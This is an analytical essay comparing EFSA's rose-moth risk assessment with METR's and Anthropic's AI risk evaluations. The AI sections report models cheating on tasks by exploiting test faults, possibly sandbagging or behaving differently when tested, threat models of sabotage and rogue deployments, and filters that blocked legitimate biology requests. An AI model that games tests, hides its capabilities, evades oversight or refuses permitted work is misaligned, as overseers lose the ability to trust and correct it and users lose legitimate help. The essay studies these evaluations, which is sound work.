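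### A rate 98 times lower

The Dutch plant protection service asked the Office for Risk Assessment and Research (BuRO), part of the Dutch food safety authority (NVWA), to evaluate this assessment and two others, partly because nobody had reported outbreaks to match the results. BuRO's *Evaluation of three assessments from the EFSA Panel on Plant Health* (2025) accepts the structure of the model for escaping adults. It objects mainly to the panel's estimate that 0.21% of the roses are infested, with a 90% range of 0.03% to 0.54%. In its online summary, the NVWA describes the risk as "probably considerably overestimated".

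The panel's experts had started from inspection records. When a sample of 400 roses contains no insects, up to 0.75% of the roses in the consignment could still be infested, at 95% confidence. The panel treated every rate between zero and that limit as equally probable, so it assigned each consignment with a clean sample an average rate of about 0.37%. This may fairly describe ignorance about one consignment, but the panel applied it to nearly 20,000 from Kenya. If 0.37% of the roses in each had been infested, inspectors who reliably spot insects would have found them in more than three quarters of the samples, but the actual figure was 0.69%.

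BuRO instead divided the number of infested roses that inspectors had found by the number they had examined. This gave 0.00225% for Kenya and 0.00327% for the four African countries in the calculation. The four-country figure is 98 times lower than the 0.319% that the panel had calculated from the inspection records. However, the panel's experts lowered their figure to 0.21% before using it in the model, and BuRO's four-country figure is about 64 times lower than that.

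With that rate, and everything else unchanged, the model would give roughly 800 to 2,200 escaping adults a year instead of 50,000 to 144,000, and two to five mated females instead of 115 to 330.

### What the panel's test shows

*Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment* (Baptista, Berlin and colleagues, 2026) is the panel's reply. The two sides overlap, because Roel Potting signed both the opinion and the reply but lists BuRO as his office in a set of conference slides, *The evolution of plant health and pest risk assessment in the EU* (Potting, 2025).

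The panel tested the Dutch rate by asking what inspectors would have found in 20,967 samples of 400 roses if 0.00225% of the roses in every consignment had been infested. The last column below applies the same calculation to the panel's own 0.21%:

| Insects in the sample | Samples found | Expected at 0.00225% | Expected at 0.21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 167 | 187 | about 7,600 |
| Two | 32 | 1 | about 3,200 |
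| Three | 18 | 0 | about 890 |

At a rate of 0.00225%, a sample contains 0.009 insects on average. If the insects were spread at random, few samples would contain even one, and almost none would contain two. But 50 of the 217 infested samples had two or three, so the insects must come in clusters, with some consignments or boxes much more infested than others. The panel used the Kenyan rate for samples from all four countries, but the four-country rate also gives too few samples with more than one insect. At that rate, about 271 samples would be expected to have one insect, 2 to have two and 0 to have three.

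BuRO had itself published a similar comparison. It explained the result by saying that inspectors take roses from only a few boxes and that roses in the same box probably grew close together. Baptista and colleagues answer that inspectors would in that case often miss infested boxes, and conclude that the higher rate should stay.

That conclusion does not follow. The test rules out a uniform rate, but the model uses an average, and clustering does not change the average. A rose picked at random is equally likely to be infested whether ten insects are in ten different boxes or all in one. Inspectors who take roses from a few boxes will miss more infested consignments if the insects are clustered, but when they sample an infested box they will find several insects. Over 20,000 inspections these effects should roughly cancel out.

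Clustering cannot reconcile the panel's 0.21% with the inspection results. If 0.21% were the true average, the 8.4 million roses in the test would have carried about 17,600 insects, but inspectors found 285. The finds and the inspections cover slightly different years, but this cannot explain such a large gap. Either inspectors miss more than 98% of the insects, or the average is much lower. Even if the average were 0.03%, the bottom of the panel's range, inspectors would have missed almost 90%.

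Inspectors certainly miss some insects. The panel's experts estimated that about half of the intercepted insects were eggs, which BuRO admits are harder to find than larvae. The panel also says that inspectors may stop counting once they have found several. Neither side knows what share inspectors find, and the opinion lists the effectiveness of border inspections as a key uncertainty. The inspection records therefore support the conditional conclusion that if inspectors find most of the insects, the average rate is a few thousandths of a percent. Someone could check the condition by hiding a known number of infested roses in consignments and counting how many the inspectors find.

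### Whether a moth finds a mate

BuRO also objected to the figure of one mated female per 435 adults, because it leaves out the deaths of larvae and pupae in the EU, of which only about 48% survive. BuRO's simulation, which included these deaths and allowed for samples with three insects, gave one in 690. Baptista and colleagues say that this counts mortality twice, since the model already removes the dead insects before dividing by 435. When they took the deaths out of BuRO's code, they got one in 331, which would mean that the opinion had underestimated the risk.

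The Dutch office is right about this, because a mating needs two survivors. Suppose 100 bunches each contain one male and one female larva. About 96 of the 200 larvae become adults, but both survive in only about 23 bunches (0.48 × 0.48 × 100). The panel's method in effect assumes that every survivor's partner is also alive, which would make 48 pairs.

The critics also say that the panel left out its uncertainty about mating. Baptista and colleagues reply that the final range accounts for it. But the range for mated females, 12 to 538, is the range for adults divided by a single figure, 435, and later in the reply they write that they assumed mating "with no uncertainty". EFSA's rules allow this if the panel states the assumption, and it did so in the abstract of its opinion. The range is then conditional on the figure of 435, and the panel could have defended it on that basis.

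The panel also assumed that insects in the same bunch mature at about the same time. The Dutch office BuRO pointed out that one may escape while another is still a larva and goes to waste treatment. The panel responded that BuRO had offered no data on how often this happens. The panel itself had only indirect evidence, namely that most intercepted insects are at an early stage and that roses in a bunch travel together. The assumption remains mainly because the panel made it first and critics have to supply the evidence to remove it.

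Disputes over easily checked items were short. For example, the critique identified two suspiciously large figures for rose exports to Spain and Portugal. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has since revised one from 47 million roses to 1.4 million. The panel reran its model with the corrected data, and the estimated number of mated females in the two countries fell by 11–23%.

### The missing outbreaks

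The EU has imported large numbers of roses from infested countries since at least 2011. At 115 mated females a year, more than a thousand would have emerged in suitable regions by 2023. BuRO knows of no outbreaks in those regions, and links the two outbreaks in Dutch greenhouses to imported peppers. If each of 1,000 females had a 1% chance of starting a population that someone noticed, the probability of no one noticing any would be about 1 in 23,000. So either far fewer mated females emerged, or they almost never start a population that anyone notices. In another 2023 assessment, of a moth on Peruvian asparagus, the panel had estimated that a mated female has about a 30% chance of founding a population.

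Bragard and colleagues had suggested that the moth moved to roses only recently and that Europeans buy many of the roses in regions less suitable for the moth. The 59 finds before August 2012 count against the first explanation. The second is better, since most of the mated females in the model are in regions with a marginal climate. Baptista and colleagues add that surveys can miss small outbreaks, especially on plants that nobody grows commercially. Surveys may miss some populations, but it is hard to believe that they miss nearly all populations of a pest of oranges and peppers.

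The panel says that even a much lower infestation rate would not change its conclusion. It considers roses a pathway "if potential founder populations are possible", and two mated females a year are enough for that. The conclusion is secure because this threshold is so low. But an official deciding how many consignments to inspect needs to know whether the number is nearer 2 or 300.

### Who chooses the assumptions

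The panel described what it called the worst, realistic and best cases for how the moths might meet. In the worst case, each infested rose carries two insects and one in every 11 moths is a mated female, which would give about 4,500 mated females a year even with the 3-day delay. In the realistic case, the insects are on different roses in the same bunch, and one in 435 moths is a mated female. In the best case, people discard the roses evenly across a region and throughout the year, and the moths rarely meet. The panel put the realistic case in the abstract. BuRO agrees that two insects on one rose is unrealistic, but considers the panel's "realistic" case a worst case too.

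Philosophers have argued about such choices for decades. Richard Rudner claimed in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), replies that scientists can hedge their findings instead of accepting or rejecting uncertain hypotheses. They can, for instance, give a range or state what a result depends on, until the hedged statement is beyond reasonable doubt. Policy-makers then decide what to do about the uncertainty, a division of work much like the one in EFSA's rules.

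All three of the panel's mating scenarios can be stated conditionally in this way. For example, if one in 435 escaping moths is a mated female, then 50,000 escaping moths include about 115 mated females. This is arithmetic, and readers can accept it without weighing the interests of florists against those of orange growers.

Katie Steele and Heather Douglas argue that values enter anyway. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Steele points out that advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a standard format, such as a fixed scale of probabilities. If no category fits exactly, they must choose which way to err. EFSA's pesticide experts faced this choice when they published a spread of 10–90% as 33–66%. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), looks at earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers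 from a dioxin study disagreed about which growths were tumours, and a reader who sees only the final count cannot undo such decisions.

The same reasoning applies to conditions. Many conditional statements about roses are true, but an abstract has room for only a few. By choosing one in 435 over one in 11, the panel influenced how worried its readers would be. Its assumption about home compost, that every surviving moth escapes, is more clearly a value judgement. It makes sense if missing an invasion is worse than inspecting too many roses. Someone more concerned about the cost of inspections might have assumed that half escape. Inspections and moth damage would also affect different people, since three quarters of the imported roses enter through the Netherlands, while the moth would do most of its damage further south.

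Betz could answer that the panel should have stated the compost assumption next to the result. That would have removed most of the problem for this assumption. But a model like this has dozens of inputs, and somebody must still decide which to mention. Sensitivity analysis helps by identifying the inputs that change the result most. The Commission could also choose some of the conditions itself. Jeger and colleagues already want assessors to talk to decision-makers when they define the scope of an assessment, and the two groups could agree then on how cautious the assumptions should be.

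Estimating the infestation rate, by contrast, requires no value judgement, because the rate is a fact about roses. Making the conclusion conditional on the rate would not have corrected the estimate. The 
statement "If 0.21% of the roses are infested, about 115 mated females emerge each year" follows from the panel's other assumptions even if the true rate is nowhere near 0.21%. Officials who read it would still need a scientist to tell them that the condition is false unless inspectors overlook nearly every insect.

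## METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 and the assumptions it lists

Outsiders could check the rose panel's infestation rate because the inspection records were public. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had a harder task in 2025 when it evaluated GPT-5, a model OpenAI built for ChatGPT. METR could run its own tests, but it needed facts about how OpenAI had trained the model to know whether the results were meaningful. It asked OpenAI for those facts and listed the assumptions that the answers supported.

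METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such evaluations. Companies do, however, give it access to their models. METR published its GPT-5 report on 7 August 2025, the same day OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests and summarises METR's work.

METR asked whether GPT-5 could do any of three things: make AI researchers more than ten times faster, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or obtain and keep the resources it would need to run independently of people ("rogue replication"). It tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely. It added that they would probably still be unlikely after another improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

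### From task lengths to risk

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of known length, which it mostly measures by paying people to do them. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. This was in line with several years of steady growth, and newer models have long since overtaken both.

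METR then compared this level with the one at which the risks would begin. OpenAI's summary describes GPT-5's capabilities as "far from sufficient" for the three risks, without giving a number of hours. METR was more specific in November 2025, when it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. If that doubled every four months, the faster of two past growth rates, it would reach about 7.6 hours in six months. METR's more pessimistic projection, which also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for a catastrophe by the routes it was considering.

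METR's argument about the tenfold speed-up is mainly about the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes a fraction r of the original working time, the work can go at most 1/r times faster. METR thinks checking and correcting code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, "at least in some areas", so a tenfold speed-up would require almost full automation. The qualification weakens the argument, because the limit depends on the average over all the work. If checking took 20% of the time in a quarter of the work and none in the rest, the average would be 5%, and the work could go up to twenty times faster.

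METR also had evidence that good test results do not guarantee faster work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial also shows that whether AI makes researchers "ten times faster" is close to a well-defined question, since timing them with and without AI could in principle settle it.

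The 20-hour level is about nine times GPT-5's time horizon, so the measurement could be considerably wrong without changing the conclusion. The large margin for the flame retardant BEH-TEBP gives that assessment the same protection against error.

### What METR took on trust

An error of that size was still possible if GPT-5 had deliberately done badly in the tests. METR had an automated monitor review 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of this. But it also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and METR acknowledged that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures. METR therefore relied partly on three assumptions about the model, which it put to OpenAI in an "assurance checklist".

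METR assumed that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5 in a way that would make it hide relevant information. OpenAI replied that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that no training had directly pushed the model to disguise bad intentions in its reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. METR also assumed no reason to expect a jump in the model's ability to mislead testers or sabotage research. OpenAI said that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the traces were less informative than METR assumed. METR's third assumption was that its results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers knew. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

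In August, METR treated these answers as evidence and judged a sudden jump in the model's abilities unlikely. That is a judgement about how probable the assumption is, and EFSA would include it in the overall probability. In November, METR instead wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed them to be true, so its November conclusion is conditional in EFSA's sense.

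Several of the answers are about what OpenAI knew, rather than about the model. A company could truthfully say it knows of no technique that would drastically improve its model, then discover one a month later. Verifying the answers would help detect wrong ones, but METR's assumptions could still be false if OpenAI had missed something.

Readers also need the exact wording, because "no direct training pressure" does not exclude indirect pressure. But Sato, answering questions for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had removed the checklist's specific language from the published report, and that none of its removals affected the report's conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. OpenAI's answers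 came fairly close to such claims, so it is a pity that the public has only summaries of the answers.

### The assumptions against EFSA's list

The November report repeats the three assumptions almost word for word and adds two. One is that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI. The other is that the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure were reasonable. EFSA asks assessors to record six things about each uncertainty they leave out of their probability. METR makes clear where each of its five arises and, for all but the last, what it assumed. This is how it did on the other four items, taking the August summary and the November report together:

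| Assumption | Cause stated? | Direction stated? | Reason for not quantifying? | Possible remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not make the model hide information | Yes: pressure during training | Yes: it would be more capable than it seemed | Partly: METR has no good way to rule this out | Yes: review more reasoning traces, design more targeted tests |
| The ability to mislead or sabotage did not jump | Yes: a sudden change in the model | Yes: as above | No | Yes: as above |
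| OpenAI's evidence agrees with METR's | Yes: tools or results METR has not seen | Partly: better tools would raise performance | No | Partly: METR tried other software set-ups |
| No easy opportunity for sabotage at OpenAI | Yes: reliance on the model for critical work | Yes: the risk would be higher | Partly: it is hard to decide which sabotage to cover | Yes: work more closely with the company |
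| The 20-hour figure rests on reasonable assumptions | Yes: a breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power | Yes: capabilities would grow faster | Partly: METR had made forecasts for only eight months | Yes: study companies' plans in advance |

METR's report does well on the causes, directions and remedies of its uncertainties. It is weakest at explaining why METR could not quantify an uncertainty, which EFSA's rose panel also left out. The entry on sabotage is a partial exception, because if METR cannot say what would count, the question is not yet well-defined, which is one of the two reasons EFSA accepts for not quantifying an uncertainty. OpenAI's supporting information for the last assumption is confidential, so readers cannot judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

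METR goes further than EFSA requires in some respects. It prints OpenAI's assurances next to the assumptions they support, whereas EFSA's list doesn't include who vouches for an assumption. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the November report and could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

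In a section on how it could be wrong, METR recalculates the time horizon under other assumptions. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs as successes raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, still below 20 hours.

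But METR does not combine these doubts into an overall probability. It calls the risks "unlikely", which on EFSA's scale means 10–33%. A 10–33% probability that a new model will make AI researchers ten times faster would not be reassuring, so METR presumably meant something lower, but readers cannot tell how much lower. In the November report, METR describes what seems to be the same August finding as "unlikely" in one place and "very unlikely" in another.

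METR also concludes that the overall risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months is "very low" if the trend continues. EFSA does not allow such words without a number. METR says only that it cannot rule out sudden breaks in the trend. That wording complies with EFSA's ban on magnitude words, but it does not help readers judge the assumption that matters most to the forecast.

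### When cheating spoiled the measurement

The August 2025 conclusion covered only one further improvement like the step from o3 to GPT-5, which had multiplied the time horizon by 1.5. Another such step would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes. By June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, models were well past that point, and METR could no longer measure by how much.

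GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks did not allow. What METR did with those attempts had changed the estimate by about 40% in November, but now it changed everything:

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
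| Leave out | Not reported | 71 hours |
| Count as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

When METR excluded the cheating, the 95% confidence interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. METR reported all three results and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. In EFSA's terms, the question about the time horizon was inconclusive.

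METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. In 2025 METR had measured each model partly to check whether the trend still held, but in 2026 it used the trend in place of a measurement that had failed, so it could no longer use that measurement to detect a break in the trend. The scores from OpenAI gave some protection against missing a break, but METR had to trust the company for those.

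It is also unclear whether the 20-hour limit held. It applied to the six months after November 2025, and METR's standard estimate for a model evaluated a month later was below it. But the confidence interval for that estimate reaches 40 hours, and the other two estimates are far higher. The problem has persisted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

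### From assurances to access

In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it warned that outside evaluators cannot confirm this by testing a model shortly before its release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

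METR had started seeking more access earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The word "plausibly" is not on EFSA's scale. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The conclusion is less reassuring than the 2025 finding on rogue replication but does not contradict it, because rogue replication requires a model to sustain itself independently.

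The companies could withdraw from that exercise without METR disclosing it. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. EFSA's panels do not depend on rose importers' goodwill in this way.

METR has also become more willing to challenge developers' reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One weak point was a staff survey with a small sample, which asked the kind of questions that METR's own research had shown are hard to get accurate answers to. By September METR had changed its question. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked both whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at the company and whether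 AI had already done so during the model's development.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. This let METR examine things it had taken on trust in 2025, at least at one company. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

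The new estimate suggests that the trend had changed at Anthropic around the time METR was assuming it would continue at OpenAI. METR's forecast had allowed for fairly fast growth, so it would not be wrong just because this assumption failed. The estimate also does not mean that AI had covered a fifth of the distance to the tenfold level of 2025, because that level referred to the speed of researchers, whereas the estimate refers to the growth of capabilities, which also depends on computing power.

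On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions anyway, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers now have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, rather than OpenAI's answers to a checklist, as in 2025. METR says much of the unseen evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

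## Claude Opus 4 and a risk its developer could not rule out

METR listed assumptions where it lacked evidence about GPT-5. Anthropic had faced a similar gap in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction. It applied an existing rule instead of making an assumption. The rule, which Anthropic had written earlier, required stricter safeguards when there was doubt about a model.

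### The threshold and the evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, using "capability thresholds" and sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic released every model before Opus 4 under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protection against persistent misuse and sophisticated non-state thieves.

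The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate degree, make, acquire or use such weapons.

Anthropic relied on proxy tasks that test relevant knowledge and skills. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, and some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat scenarios to avoid encouraging anyone to try them.

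When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3. As Anthropic explained in its announcement, its policy requires ASL-3 both for models that have reached a threshold and for models that it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safe enough for ASL-2, so it added more than 100 security controls and software that blocks a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. It could remove these protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

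The rule required the step once Anthropic could not place the model well below the threshold, though the company also called it "precautionary", as if it had been optional. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, however, Anthropic had chosen to put the stricter safeguards in place for its next most advanced model without waiting to find out whether that model would need them.

### How "cannot rule out" differs from "inconclusive"

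On EFSA's scale, an inconclusive finding means a probability of 0–100%. "Cannot rule out" excludes only probabilities close to zero, so Anthropic's experts may have thought the probability that Opus 4 had reached the threshold was 5% or 70%. In EFSA's terms, they lacked practical certainty that it had not reached it. EFSA wants decision-makers to set the level of certainty they need, but Anthropic's rule contains only the phrase "sufficiently far below". The question is also not quite well-defined, because no study could settle whether help is "significant" until someone decides how much help counts as significant.

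A default action can work with this little information. Suppose that safeguards do 1 unit of harm if the model is harmless and prevent a net 49 units if it is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worthwhile when 49p > 1 − p, or when p is above 2%, so the company does not need to know whether p is 5% or 70%.

EFSA's flame retardant panel also used a default when it treated a chemical as genotoxic because a cell test was positive and nobody had tested it in animals. EFSA's default gives the chemical a scientific label and leaves officials to decide what to do about it, whereas Anthropic's default leads directly to an action.

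### When the assessor also decides

EFSA's inconclusive findings on flame retardants triggered no action by themselves, and 14 years passed between the first assessment and the second. A rule set in advance that requires safeguards until a risk is ruled out avoids such delays. It also gives a company that believes its model is harmless a reason to test it, because the company has to pay for the safeguards until it can show this. If Anthropic needed safeguards only after finding proof of danger, it could save money by not testing.

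EFSA's arrangement has the advantage of letting officials weigh the downsides of precaution for everyone. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests, and this has been a problem with later models. The biologists whose requests its Claude Fable 5 model blocked had no vote on the original rule. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%.

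A more serious danger is that the company that bears the burden of the default also judges whether it applies, and can rewrite it. On 14 May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company needed to meet it.

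On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research. It determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests on a later model, the company now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging the overall risk.

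The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions. The 2025 rule had already provided for doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold by requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic could reply that a threshold is of little use when nobody can judge this with confidence, but that is a reason to find a better threshold.

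A default action also helps only if the company carries it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran these chats without the filters for eleven months. Anthropic had called its filters central to ASL-3's protection against misuse, so any judgement that this protection was adequate assumed that the filters were on.

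### OpenAI's precaution and the newest models

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system met this threshold, but treated it as High and activated the matching safeguards. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of staff who thought releasing the system without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

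OpenAI described this as a choice, whereas Anthropic's policy required the higher level. The two companies' phrases also differ in meaning, since "cannot rule out" excludes only very low probabilities and "no definitive evidence" excludes only very high ones. If both were true of the same model, a reader would know only that its developer was not certain either way.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's approach to other developers. NTI also asks how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop someone misusing the system, since a precautionary label doesn't protect people if the safeguards behind it are slow.

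By September 2026 Anthropic's uncertainty concerned a higher threshold. In its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and concludes "with some uncertainty" that it falls short of the threshold for new ones. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, an arrangement Anthropic has kept for version 5.2, released in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

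### "Very low", without a number

As Anthropic moved away from thresholds, more came to depend on how it described the overall risk. It had begun in October 2025 with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, added three other risks. These are some of the ratings since the pilot:

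| Date | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
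| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Anthropic says on its website that the reports "quantify risk", but it gives no probability with any of these ratings. The February report does quantify the size of the harm. It focuses on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, at least 50% in relative terms. A 50% increase would raise a 4% likelihood to 6%. In that case, a 1% probability of such sabotage would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and a 10% probability would add 0.2, and some readers would call both increases "very low".

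Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add to the existing risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two could differ greatly, so each needs its own figure.

Without figures, it is hard to tell how much a change of wording means. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected an error in its summary for Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, in its August report, it raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) treated this as news.

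EFSA would also object to how Anthropic uses the ratings. EFSA leaves decision-makers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but in February Anthropic concluded directly from its ratings that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

### What the August rating assumes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The first claim is therefore much like one of METR's listed assumptions, except that Anthropic says it is probably true.

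EFSA would want that judgement included in an overall probability. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the first claim is true and 10% if it is false, and Anthropic is 95% sure it is true. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, most of which comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

Anthropic did something similar in words. Its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the misalignment they covered, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. EFSA's rules call for the same kind of adjustment. But Mowshowitz points out that another of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been rated "very low" anyway, and this would have been hard to miss if the ratings had been numbers.

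Verbal probabilities also make it hard to check how Anthropic combined its arguments. It calls severe, undetected misalignment across a wide range of situations "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reader starts at 50% and any one of the arguments would lower this to 20%, dividing the odds by four. If the arguments are independent, all four together divide the odds by 256 and lower the probability to about 0.4%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at 20%. The correct probability is presumably somewhere between, because a model that could evade oversight would undermine several of the arguments at once.

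Strictly speaking, EFSA's ban on magnitude words applies only to uncertainties left outside a stated probability, and Anthropic gives no probability. If Anthropic published one, that probability would have to cover everything the company now calls "unlikely". For anything it still could not quantify, Anthropic would have to state an assumption without calling the uncertainty large or small. Some of its listed limitations already come close to this, such as the warning that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic would also have to replace "substantial uncertainty" about new weapons with a range, and officials would probably be most interested in its upper end.

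### What reviewers could check

METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it thought Anthropic's tests might have missed some misbehaviour, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test (METR, 2026). It also found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

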